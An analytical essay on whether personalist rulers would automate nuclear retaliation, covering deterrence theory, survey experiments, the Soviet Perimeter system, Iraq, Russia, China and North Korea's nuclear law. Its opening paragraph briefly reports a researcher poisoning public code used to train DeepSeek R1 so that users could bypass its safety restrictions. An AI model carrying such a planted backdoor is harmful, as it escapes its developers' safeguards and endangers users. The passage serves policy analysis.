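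Outsiders can interfere with a machine too. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that in 2025 a security researcher working alone planted malicious text in public code repositories used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which gave users a way around the model's safety restrictions. A ruler could train his launch system only on private data, but he would then need people to collect and guard that data.

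Capable AI might greatly reduce the number of people who maintain the system while giving more power to the few who train and audit it. A suspicious ruler could have three engineers from rival services trace every wire in a device made of relays, but no comparable inspection exists for a large AI model. Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should have a remote off-switch under human control, hard-wired so that it works even if the AI does not behave as intended. If a launch system is meant to outlast the ruler, someone else would have to hold that switch.

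## Does a ruler gain from retaliation after his own death?

Retaliation after a ruler's death does him no good. People who expect a personalist ruler to keep the launch decision to himself can therefore argue that a machine would expose him to false launches and disloyal technicians while he lives, for the sake of retaliation he will never see. People who expect him to trust a machine reply that it could protect him before any attack, because an enemy who believes that killing him will bring nuclear retaliation may leave him alone.

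If an enemy would gain *G* by killing the ruler, would lose *L* from retaliation, and puts the chance of retaliation at *q*, the attack makes sense only if *G* is greater than *qL*. Suppose the enemy would lose 50 times as much from the destruction of a city as it would gain from killing the ruler. A 2 per cent chance of retaliation would then cancel the gain. But *q* is the enemy's estimate, and a machine the enemy has never heard of does not raise it. Some rulers may want revenge for its own sake, but a ruler who only wants to stay alive benefits from the machine only if the enemy believes it makes retaliation more likely.

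### Giving up the choice

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book, that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the person who makes it, as long as the other side believes him. He took an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives carries a bomb in his jacket and keeps a hand on the detonator. The London police could easily arrest him, but they leave him alone because they think he would blow himself up along with them.

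Governments find it harder to be so convincing, because an enemy will expect a government that has threatened nuclear war to reconsider when the moment comes. Schelling's solution is for the government to give up the option of backing down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. He thought people proposed letting American field commanders use nuclear weapons partly because an enemy would expect soldiers to hesitate less than politicians. Some French commentators suggested putting their country's nuclear force legally beyond civilian control. Automated launch goes further, since a computer will fire whenever its launch conditions are met, even if firing has become pointless.

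The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn (2014) describes an extreme version of automatic retaliation in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, a magazine's reprint of a passage from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. Kahn imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, that could destroy all human life. It would sit deep underground, connected to a computer and hundreds of sensors across the United States, and would go off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country.

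Kahn invented the Doomsday Machine to show its flaws. If deterrence failed, it would kill too many people, and no one could intervene. He thought that even if people controlled it instead of a computer, neither NATO nor the United States would spend billions to give a few individuals such power over the world. He expected most decision-makers to accept a large risk of surprise attack, or come close to surrender, before buying one. His main reason was that both superpowers were broadly content with what they had.

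Some of these objections are weaker for a personalist ruler. He is used to holding the power of life and death alone, and if he expects an invasion, he is not content with the status quo. His missiles would also threaten only the enemy, which makes his system closer to what Kahn called a Homicide Pact Machine, under which each side destroys the other. But Kahn's objection about control still applies, and it should bother a ruler who insists on deciding everything himself.

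In a list reproduced by the Hudson Institute, Kahn wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents and controllable. Automated launch may well be frightening and inexorable, but it can't persuade an adversary who doesn't know it exists. The plot of Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, which borrowed Kahn's machine, depends on this secrecy. Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's, recounts that the film's Soviet leader installs the device before telling the world about it, and then a rogue American commander sends a bomber that sets it off. The Soviet Union's real Perimeter system had the same weakness as a deterrent because Moscow kept it secret.

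The machine can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows it exists and believes that someone has switched it on and that enough missiles would survive a first strike. The enemy must also know which actions would trigger a launch, be able to stop its own forces from taking them, and believe it will be safe if it holds back. If the machine seems likely to launch by mistake, the enemy may decide to destroy it while it can.

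### Why the survivors might prefer a deal

Once an enemy has killed the ruler, the threat of retaliation has failed to deter, and carrying it out can only make matters worse for the survivors. This is true in any state, but an enemy has more reason to expect restraint from the survivors of a personalist regime. The enemy's quarrel may have been mainly with the ruler, so his death could settle it. The ruler's officers also owed their posts to him personally, so his death may leave them with no one to obey. In a party regime, colleagues who already share power can name a new leader, and officers still have an institution to obey.

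An heir or general who takes over inherits an unused arsenal, which he can trade for recognition, money or a safe exile. He may also have wanted the ruler gone. If he fires the arsenal, he loses his best bargaining asset and probably his life.

The Greek news site Flash's *Εντολή Κιμ να πατηθεί το κουμπί των πυρηνικών σε περίπτωση που δολοφονηθεί* reports that Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, thinks the North Korean officers responsible for a retaliatory strike would feel obliged to carry it out, now that the country has written retaliation into its constitution. They might also have a more selfish reason. Men who have killed for a dictator may expect any new government to execute them, and a foreign promise of mercy would do little to protect them if their own countrymen reached them first.

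An heir who wants a deal may also be unable to deliver one, because ending a war takes a government that its own troops obey. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes two examples from Schelling. In 1945 the United States wanted a Japanese government that could order soldiers on the Pacific islands to surrender. In 1847 General Winfield Scott was persuaded to halt outside Mexico City, because an advance might scatter the officials there and leave him nobody to negotiate with.

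An enemy that kills a personalist ruler may leave nobody with clear authority to end the war, which is the problem Scott was trying to avoid. Several men might claim to be in charge, and a missile commander ordered to cease fire could not tell whether the order was legitimate. If the enemy foresees this, it may be more reluctant to attack. But if only the ruler could order a launch, his death also leaves nobody with authority to retaliate. Automated launch would allow retaliation without him, but it would make the war even harder to end, because the machine could go on firing after an heir had accepted the enemy's terms.

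### When the heir is family

A ruler without an heir may not care what happens after he dies. But one who plans to leave the state to his children, as Kim Jong Un's father and grandfather did, has a good deal to lose from retaliation. He still wants the enemy to fear it, but if the enemy attacks anyway, he would probably prefer that his heir survive to negotiate. An enemy that understands this has less reason to believe his threat to retaliate.

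Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ruler faces a 10 per cent chance of a fatal strike over ten years if the enemy expects no retaliation, and 5 per cent if it expects retaliation. His daughter has a 60 per cent chance of surviving the strike, but if a machine then retaliates, the enemy's reply will certainly kill her. Her chance of dying from the strike or the enemy's reply is 4 per cent without a machine and 5 per cent with one that the enemy believes in, even though the strike is half as likely. A false launch would kill them both, and adding the earlier invented figure of a 2 per cent chance of one brings the risk with a machine to about 7 per cent for each of them. The machine therefore lowers the ruler's risk from 10 per cent but raises his daughter's from 4 per cent.

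A ruler who has chosen his daughter as heir could design the system to launch only if she died too. But she would then have to signal to it that she was alive, and everyone at court would know whom he had chosen, with the usual danger of naming an heir. He might instead rely on her to retaliate. She may hate the people who killed her father, and she may need to look ruthless to generals who doubt her. But she also has more to gain than anyone else from a settlement that leaves the family in power.

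### What happens when people read an automated threat

Whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable is partly an empirical question. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, studied it with three preregistered survey experiments in Britain. They expected people to find automated threats more believable than threats a human leader would carry out, and to be more willing to give in to them.

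All three experiments used a story set in 2030. The war in Ukraine is over, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

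The researchers varied who would carry out the threat. In one version, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that he had given the order. In the other, a computer would make the final decision. Russia's artificial intelligence would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and the agencies confirmed that the system was on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and the chance that it would use one by accident even if NATO did not. They also rated their support for Britain joining in the forbidden attacks on a seven-point scale.

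The first study, in September 2023, sampled 800 members of the public, with quotas for sex, age and ethnicity. The second, in February 2024, sampled about 1,060. It dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision, since a real system might include a human override. The third, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of parliament and used the milder wording. Each MP read both versions, in random order, because the sample was small.

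| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Significantly higher | No significant change |
| Support for crossing the line | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of accidental use | Up more than 13 points | Significantly higher | No significant change |

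In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it. Automation had no significant effect on how threatening people found Russia, or on their support for military spending or nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, had already pushed these attitudes close to their limits.

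*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also reports how people reacted to a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first study, 35 per cent of respondents who received this warning thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent of those who received either of the explicit nuclear threats. Support for crossing the line was 54 per cent after the vague warning and 45 per cent after the explicit threats. A ruler can therefore get a sizeable effect by explicitly threatening to use nuclear weapons, even without involving a machine.

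Of the three samples, the MPs most resemble the people a dictator needs to impress. They put the chance of nuclear use at almost the same level after the ordinary threat (38.5 per cent) and the automated one (39.1 per cent). Yet automation made them about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.02). On the full seven-point scale, the shift was only 0.18 points.

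Oddly, automation made the MPs more cautious but did not make them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. First, some MPs may have backed down to avoid the worst outcome because they were less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology and because nobody can reason with a computer in a crisis. Second, the MPs may have thought an unprecedented threat would make retreat easier to justify to voters. The experiments do not test either explanation.

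Backing down makes sense to the extent that it lowers the chance of a nuclear strike. But in the first study, automation raised the public's estimate of that chance by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 points if it did not, so automation gave people no more reason to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz think that the fear of an accident could itself encourage retreat. It might in a short crisis, but a government that faced such a machine for years could decide that the machine was dangerous however carefully the government behaved.

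The study concludes that automated threats can bring some advantage in a crisis, even for a state trying to seize territory, and that this may tempt governments to adopt them. It calls such systems extremely dangerous and says its results are not an argument for building one. It also considers the incentive somewhat limited because the MPs' estimates did not change. A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), describes the changes in attitude, of 9 to 13 points, as "meaningful but modest" and says most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use.

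The experiments measure how people on the threatened side react. They cannot show whether a dictator would build the system, because nobody asked dictators or their officials what they would give up to get this effect. In the experiments' scenario, Putin is alive and his threat protects an invasion. A threat to avenge a ruler's death differs in ways that could raise or lower the value of automation. A machine might add more credibility because the human alternative would be a frightened heir, who is less convincing than Putin. But retaliation for an attack on a country's leadership is already easier to believe than a nuclear strike over Estonia, which leaves a machine less to add.

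### Claiming to have a machine

The experiments also left out the ruler's hardest problem, which is convincing the enemy that the system is on. Respondents were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed it. A ruler who could convince the enemy without building the system would get the deterrent benefit without the risk of a false launch.

In 1959, Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". His colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling suspected that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles that could reach Washington at the time. He thought the United States was rich enough to find something better than such a performance, but conceded that Khrushchev may have needed a shortcut. A poor dictatorship may need a similar shortcut for the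 same reason.

The example of the ruler and his daughter can include a false claim. The table uses the same invented numbers. It leaves out the risk from disloyal technicians, and including that risk would make the real machine look worse.

| What the ruler does | What the enemy believes | Ruler's chance of dying | Daughter's chance of dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds nothing and claims nothing | There is no machine | 10% | 4% |
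| Builds the machine | The machine is real | About 7% | About 7% |
| Builds the machine | There is no machine | About 12% | About 12% |
| Only claims to have built it | The machine is real | 5% | 2% |
| Only claims to have built it | There is no machine | 10% | 4% |

Whatever the enemy believes, the ruler and his daughter are both safer if he falsely claims to have the machine than if he builds it. Building it can help him only by making the enemy more likely to believe him. If the enemy were certain to believe in a real machine, the ruler's own risk would be about 7 per cent with one, and lower with a bluff that had more than a 60 per cent chance of working. His daughter is better off with the bluff even if it is sure to fail.

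Outsiders would have trouble telling a real automated launch system from a fake one. The ruler could dig a bunker, put up aerials and hold an exercise without connecting the equipment to a missile. Even a ruler with a real system is unlikely to share its software as proof, and Schwartz and Horowitz doubt that anyone could reliably verify a treaty against automated launch.

They also list factors that would make a claim to have such a machine more believable. Recent progress in AI makes the technology plausible, and a ruler who is losing a war may seem desperate enough to use it. The claim may be easier to believe from an autocrat known to distrust his own military. If so, the reputation for distrust that makes a personalist ruler's human successors look unreliable would also help him bluff about having a machine.

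Schwartz and Horowitz note that a leader caught lying publicly about automation would find it harder to convince anyone later. This should worry Putin in the Estonian scenario, because he would still be in office after NATO called his bluff. It is less of a deterrent to a ruler who lies about what will happen after his death, because the enemy can test that claim only by killing him, and he would not be alive to suffer the damage to his reputation.

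But the enemy knows that he has little to lose by lying, and will discount what he says. IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* reports that North Korean law calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system, but such wording is easy to publish. A doubtful threat may still deter if the possible loss is large enough. An enemy that sees a 10 per cent chance that the machine is real, and a 30 per cent chance that a real one would get a missile through after a first strike, faces a 3 per cent risk of retaliation. That is more than the 2 per cent needed to cancel the gain in the earlier example. The calculation would be different for an enemy that expected a nuclear attack from him anyway, since holding back would not make it safe.

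If a ruler falsely claims to have a machine that will retaliate after his death, technicians who know it is fake can sell that information to a foreign intelligence service, and the enemy may then feel free to strike. A leak confirming that a real machine exists supports his threat, as long as it does not also reveal how to disable the machine. A ruler therefore has little need to build one if he can keep a handful of people quiet for decades, but he has more reason to do so if he expects foreign spies to learn the truth.

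## What the Soviet Union, Iraq, Russia and China have done

In the 1980s the Soviet Union secretly built Perimeter, a "dead hand" system that is the best-documented attempt to use a machine to pass on the decision to retaliate. By most accounts a human still had to take the last step, and the Soviet Union was a party regime rather than a personalist one. The closest known case of a personalist ruler delegating authority over comparable weapons in advance is Saddam Hussein, who gave soldiers the authority to use Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. Vladimir Putin's Russia and Xi Jinping's China have large nuclear arsenals, but outsiders know much less about who could fire them if the leader died.

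### Why Moscow wanted Perimeter

Much of the first-hand testimony comes from interviews that a Pentagon contractor held with former Soviet officers, officials and weapons designers as the Cold War ended. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull recorded some of the interviews on tape and others only in notes (*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995).

Witnesses describe a Soviet Union that had plenty of missiles but doubted it could get a launch order to them. A. S. Kalashnikov, who had spent years testing missiles, called communications the Soviet "Achilles' heel". A single military cable ran from Moscow to the Far East. He calculated that after an all-out American strike, only 2 per cent of the surviving silos would be able to launch. Two research institutes had put the figure at 6 and 10 per cent.

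The main plan was therefore to launch before the American warheads landed. Colonel-General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, said that radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact. A decision then took 13 seconds to reach every launch site from Moscow. The plan required the leaders to be alive, reachable and willing to believe the radar. Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich, who wrote strategy for the General Staff, said that flocks of geese had caused false warnings.

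New American missiles in Europe could have eliminated even those minutes. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a book about the system, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to deploy the Pershing II. Vitalii Kataev, a senior arms adviser in the party's Central Committee, said Pershings lacked the range to reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

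Danilevich recalled that Soviet engineers first worked on preventing unauthorised launches and only later took up what he called the opposite question, how to guarantee that the weapons would fire. These witnesses give foreign attack as the motive for the later work. This is what one would expect on the third view, that fear of attack matters more than the type of regime.

### How Perimeter worked

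The fullest popular account is by Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. He drew on long conversations with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the rocket forces who had helped build the system. Combined with the interviews, his account gives this sequence:

1. In a crisis, someone in authority switches the system on. On ordinary days it can do nothing.
2. Sensors watch for the light, ground tremors, radiation and air pressure that a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory would produce.
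3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it still has a line to the General Staff.
4. If the line works, and between 15 minutes and an hour pass without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, on the assumption that someone who can order retaliation is still alive.
5. If the line is dead, launch authority passes at once to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
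6. If those officers decide to fire, they launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. In flight, the rockets broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles.

The officers on duty might include a minister sent in during the crisis or be led by a 25-year-old straight from the academy, according to Thompson's article, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*.

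Korobushin said the command rockets sat in silos built to withstand 240 kilograms of pressure per square centimetre, more than twice the minimum he gave for ordinary Soviet silos. Kataev added that each rocket served its own cluster of missiles. Danilevich said the broadcast automatically triggered the remaining weapons, so the silo crews apparently had no decision to make. The United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but Danilevich agreed with his interviewer that in the American system somebody had to press a button first.

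Perimeter automated the steps before and after the decision to retaliate. A machine transferred launch authority to a handful of duty officers, who decided whether to retaliate. If they ordered a launch, other machines transmitted the order. The officers' decision replaced those of all the surviving missile crews.

Accounts differ on who could switch the system on. Thompson told KPBS (2009) that it was somebody in the Defence Ministry. Bruce Blair, a former American missile-launch officer who publicised the system in 1993, described a coded instruction from the Kremlin, according to The Independent. A personalist ruler would care a great deal whether his defence minister could activate such a system.

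Accounts also differ on the delay. Horowitz and colleagues describe it as a period when the General Staff could order a halt. In Thompson's version, the delay applies only while the line is working, and if the line is dead the transfer is immediate. A commander who survived but whose telephone was broken would then have no time to intervene.

### Whether officers or sensors would have fired

If sensors could launch the command rockets directly, Perimeter was an automated launch system. The witnesses contradict one another on this point.

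| Witness | Position | What he said about automatic firing |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, December 1992 | Former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces | It is in place and needs nobody to push a button, but it stays off except in a crisis |
| Danilevich, December 1992 | Former General Staff strategist | It could have caused an accidental nuclear war, and the idea went no further |
| Kataev, June 1993 | Former Central Committee adviser | Leaders lift a block at the centre, and sensors then launch the command rockets |
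| Viktor Surikov, September 1993 | Missile-system designer | His team designed it, but the Chief of the General Staff rejected it |
| Yarynich, in accounts from 2009 and later | Former rocket forces colonel | Duty officers make the final decision |

Hines and colleagues summarise Surikov's account, which is the most detailed. Surikov said that he and his subordinates designed a trigger that would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. He presented it to the director of his institute and to the Central Committee secretary in charge of military industry, and both approved. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who became Chief of the General Staff in September 1984, then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted.

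If Surikov was right, Korobushin told an American interviewer about a system that he had helped to stop. The record of Korobushin's interview is also ambiguous, because he describes a system in place "right now" and then explains what "would have" triggered it. The record comes from notes of a conversation in Russian, though, so the verb tenses prove little. Danilevich's interview, which Hines taped, is somewhat unclear too. Danilevich first describes a rocket that launches after instruments register a massive strike, and only later says that nobody built the fully automatic version.

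Kataev's account is harder to explain away, because he described how the automatic trigger worked and dated the system to the early 1980s. But he was answering a question about whether the missiles were operational by then, and the command rockets could have been in service without the automatic trigger.

Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the interviews in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* and left open whether the automatic trigger ever became fully operational. The most likely explanation is that the Soviet Union deployed command rockets that required a human decision to launch, and that engineers designed a trigger that needed no human decision but senior officers rejected it. This fits the accounts of Surikov, Danilevich and Yarynich. Korobushin and Kataev may have been describing that design, or an option that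 the other men did not know about. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* also reports that the system was not totally automatic. When Blair made his claims in 1993, other specialists thought them unlikely but by no means impossible.

None of the five described a machine that could start a war on an ordinary day, and even the two who believed the automatic trigger existed said that leaders would have to enable it first.

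### What Soviet leaders gave up

Soviet leaders gave up less authority than the name Dead Hand suggests, and Perimeter may even have given them more freedom. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Yarynich and another Russian specialist, who told Thompson that the system was meant to stop an overeager Soviet leader from launching too early. A leader facing an uncertain warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, which would avoid a catastrophe if the warning was false and still let somebody retaliate if it was real.

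This purpose would also explain the secrecy, since only Soviet leaders needed to know about a device meant to calm them. According to a columnist in West Hawaii Today (2012), Yarynich thought it utter stupidity to hide a deterrent from the enemy. A personalist ruler would benefit in the same way, because he has as much reason as anyone to want an extra half-hour before deciding. This weakens the objection that a machine must take away his freedom to choose, at least for a system that stays off until he wants it and leaves the last step to people.

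But the Soviet regime was so different from a personalist one that the precedent is weak evidence about whether a personalist ruler would build the system. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the party while the problem was taking shape, was not a ruler like Saddam. At an exercise in 1972, he trembled when asked to push a launch button and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. Danilevich said that Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and left them to the minister. After a massive stroke in January 1976, Brezhnev did very little, and decisions about strategic forces passed to the missile-building industry.

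The Soviet system had no single dominant ruler, so a marshal could block Surikov's trigger even though a party official responsible for military industry had approved the design. In a personalist regime, the ruler's approval would have settled the matter. A personalist ruler may be less likely than a Politburo to ask for an automatic trigger, because he guards his authority more jealously, but he would be more likely to get one if he asked.

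Soviet commanders were also willing to trust certain institutions with nuclear weapons. In the early years, a special directorate of the Defence Ministry stored the warheads apart from the missiles, and its staff would have armed them only on an order from above (Podvig 2025). Naval weapons were an exception, because ships' crews took custody of them once they were aboard. Later missiles were kept ready with their warheads attached. A ruler who had set his armed services against each other would find it harder to allow this change.

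Korobushin said that Soviet crews had mines and other devices ready to destroy their missiles and silos if enemy troops were about to overrun them. The Soviet Union did not respond to the risk of capture by giving crews permission to fire. Its arsenal was thus meant to fail safe in an invasion and fail deadly after a nuclear strike. By contrast, Pakistan's Nasr crews could also fire in an invasion, according to Narang.

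Danilevich thought better weapons had removed much of the need for a dead hand. Missiles that can launch within seconds of an order leave more of the warning time for several leaders to confer, instead of one man deciding in a minute or two. Mobile missiles and submarines can survive an attack and be launched when an order comes. North Korea or Iraq could not have afforded these weapons on the Soviet scale.

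### Saddam Hussein's standing orders

Saddam was a personalist ruler who had spent more than a decade protecting himself from his own army. Yet in April 1990, four months before he invaded Kuwait, he said publicly that if Israel bombed any Iraqi base or city, his forces had "an advance order to hit back", even without an order from a top commander. Iraqi media carried the speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Said to Have Standing Orders for Attack on Israel*.

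That is pre-delegation with an oddly low threshold, since one bomb on one airfield would have been enough. Saddam was apparently thinking of an Israeli attack. Israeli aircraft had destroyed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the American senator Bob Dole, who met Saddam in April 1990, said Saddam feared another such raid.

Saddam's order, as reported, did not mention chemical weapons. But he had announced earlier that Iraq would answer an Israeli attack with them, so anyone who heard both statements could conclude that local commanders were free to use gas. Saddam presumably wanted Israel to draw that conclusion, so his public statements are poor evidence of what his missile crews could do.

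Records of private meetings are more useful, since Saddam did not make them for a foreign audience. *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001*, by Woods, Palkki and colleagues, examines a large collection of recordings that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that looked for Iraq's forbidden weapons, published a transcript in which Saddam discusses an attack with Hussein Kamel, his son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes. Kamel wants him to choose between missiles, bombs and aircraft. Saddam tells him to use all of them, because the enemy will intercept missiles and at least one plane will crash. Kamel replies that the warheads are available but that somebody must specify the moment, which both men call zero hour.

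In that exchange, Saddam plans an attack himself while his son-in-law waits for instructions. It does not establish that anyone could have fired without him. According to the Washington Institute's discussion of the captured records, Kamel told Saddam in January 1991 that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready for use.

The most direct evidence of a wartime standing order came in 1995, when Iraqi officials told United Nations inspectors that Iraq had given advance authority to launch chemical and biological warheads if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad. This threshold was much higher than the earlier one, a bombed airfield. But the officials were speaking four years after the war to inspectors investigating the weapons' purpose, and they had an obvious interest in presenting the weapons as a last resort. The inspectors pointed out that such an order would not have ruled out using the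 weapons first.

During the war, American and allied aircraft bombed Baghdad for weeks, and Iraq fired Scud missiles with conventional warheads at Israel and Saudi Arabia, but it launched no chemical or biological weapons. According to the Washington Institute account, technical trouble probably does not explain this, since the weapons were ready and the Scuds reached their targets. Israel never joined the bombing and nobody used a nuclear weapon, so neither of the reported conditions for launching them arose. Iraq's restraint is therefore equally consistent with an order that Saddam gave and his officers understood, and with an arsenal that nobody could use without hearing from him.

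It is only partly clear who physically held the weapons. The army's missile troops had working launchers and trained crews. In a memoir that the CIA (2018) released, an Iraqi missile commander describes hurried test launches that continued until 28 December 1990, less than three weeks before the war. Kamel said that the warheads were available, but in the exchange about zero hour he did not say which unit had them. Saddam did keep oversight of the programmes in his family, as Quinlivan's account of coup-proofing would predict. Kamel nevertheless defected to Jordan in August 1995, and Saddam's regime had him killed soon after he returned.

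If the officials told the truth, the case counts against the strongest form of the first view, that a ruler who fears coups never shares the decision. Saddam shared it when he expected a decisive attack and stood to lose his communications. He did so five months into a crisis, much as Arceneaux's theory predicts for a state with dangers at home and a far stronger enemy. He might have been more careful with nuclear weapons. An officer with a few chemical warheads can kill many people, but unlike an officer with nuclear weapons, he cannot destroy the capital with one missile, and he has much less leverage over foreign powers.

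Iraq does not support the second view, that a personalist ruler would sooner trust a machine than his generals, because the advance authority that the officials described went to people. But the case also doesn't show that Saddam would have rejected a machine, since Iraq had easy alternatives and he may never have considered one.

### Russia under Putin

Putin inherited Perimeter, so its survival would not prove that he wanted it. In 2009 Thompson told ABC News that the system was still in place but on lower alert. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's rocket forces, told a Russian newspaper that it existed and was on duty. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in 2026 only that it may still be active in some form. Former president Dmitry Medvedev reminded Donald Trump of the Dead Hand during an argument on social media in July 2025, but this threat is not evidence about the equipment.

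Russia opened a new national defence command centre in December 2014 and has been modernising its nuclear communications and early-warning systems, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. These improvements may help Perimeter, but they also help a living leader's orders get through, so a government without a dead-hand system would want them too.

In Russia's ordinary chain of command, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff have nuclear briefcases like Putin's. Blair told PBS's *Russian Roulette* that in 1995, when Boris Yeltsin was president, radar operators saw a scientific rocket that resembled an American Trident missile. They reported it to their superiors, nobody could identify it, and the General Staff's war room activated all three briefcases. A personalist ruler might dislike an arrangement in which officers start the process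 and share the equipment, but Putin appoints both of the other men, which reduces the danger to him.

Russia has also responded to the risk of decapitation by threatening to fire early. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a doctrine under which Russia could consider a first strike if an enemy attacked key parts of its warning or command systems. The leader would act while he still could, so nobody would have to take over his authority, but he might start a nuclear war over damage to a radar station.

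No public source establishes who can activate Perimeter today or whether a person must still take the final step in a launch. Putin could have kept the Soviet arrangement, taken control of activation himself or ordered the system to stay off. Outside observers could not tell these possibilities apart, though each would support a different view of how personalist rulers behave.

### China under Xi

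There is less evidence of delegation to anyone in China than in the other three countries, and it is doubtful that China's regime is personalist. Johnson found no sign of pre-delegation there. China stored warheads apart from missiles long before Xi took power, so his style of rule cannot have caused that practice.

Xi's treatment of the officers in charge looks more personal. In July 2023 he replaced both the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, with men from the navy and the air force. In October 2025 the party expelled the new commander as well. The official explanation was serious crimes involving large sums of money, and corruption is easy to believe in a force that was buying missiles so quickly. But dismissing commanders and bringing in outsiders is also a standard way to guard against coups.

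Whatever the reason, a leader who has removed two missile commanders in little more than two years seems unlikely to give the third standing permission to use the missiles. The first two views both predict this, but they differ on whether he would want to give that permission to a machine, and the purges aren't evidence either way.

The growth of China's nuclear arsenal may force Xi to make choices that earlier leaders avoided. Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that China is on course to go from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. An arsenal that size is harder to keep in a few closely watched depots. This is especially difficult with submarines, because a missile at sea is useless if its warhead is ashore. The Soviet navy had to give its crews custody of warheads for the same reason. Withholding the launch codes from crews could preserve central control, but a crew that could never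 fire without Beijing would offer little protection against a decapitation strike.

### What nuclear governments have promised

In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that people, not artificial intelligence, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan calls the agreement nonbinding, and it has no treaty behind it and no means of checking compliance. Xi gave up little by agreeing if he already meant to keep the decision himself, so the agreement is consistent with the view that rulers guard their authority but cannot confirm it.

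Other governments have also been vague. In a 2022 paper to the United Nations, the United States, Britain and France said they would keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. The paper did not mention AI. An early draft of an American declaration on military AI contained similar language, but the final version that the State Department published did not mention nuclear weapons. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Russia has made no such pledge. It may want to keep an automated launch system possible, or it may see some value in leaving NATO unsure.

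A leader could promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches and still build a machine that gives a frightened lieutenant the codes. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, would arguably comply with such a promise, because a person in the bunker decides whether to fire.

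## What North Korea has written into law and what it has built

North Korea is the clearest case of a personalist ruler with nuclear weapons, and two of its published texts deal with who may fire them. A September 2022 law puts Kim Jong Un in sole command and calls for an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers the command system. A constitution that parliament revised in March 2026 lets him delegate the use of the weapons to a state command body. Neither provision mentions a machine. News reports have often treated the two provisions as one, and outsiders know much less about the country's nuclear forces than about the wording of these texts.

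### The law and the constitution

The Supreme People's Assembly, North Korea's parliament, passed the law on 8 September 2022 to replace a less detailed one from 2013. The Heritage Foundation (2022) notes that the new law places the weapons under Kim's "monolithic command" and reserves "all decisive powers" over their use to him. The 2013 law had in substance done the same by requiring a final order from the leader, under his title of supreme commander of the army.

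Davenport (2022) points out in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* that a different provision was new. If an attack by hostile forces endangers Kim's command and control, a strike follows "automatically and immediately" under an "operation plan decided in advance".

The law also set up a state nuclear command organisation to assist Kim. According to Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, Kim appoints its members, who help him at every stage from the decision to its execution. Jun Bong-geun, a professor at South Korea's diplomatic academy, expects the organisation's role to be "very nominal". He writes in *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, a commentary for APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, that nuclear command still belongs to one man.

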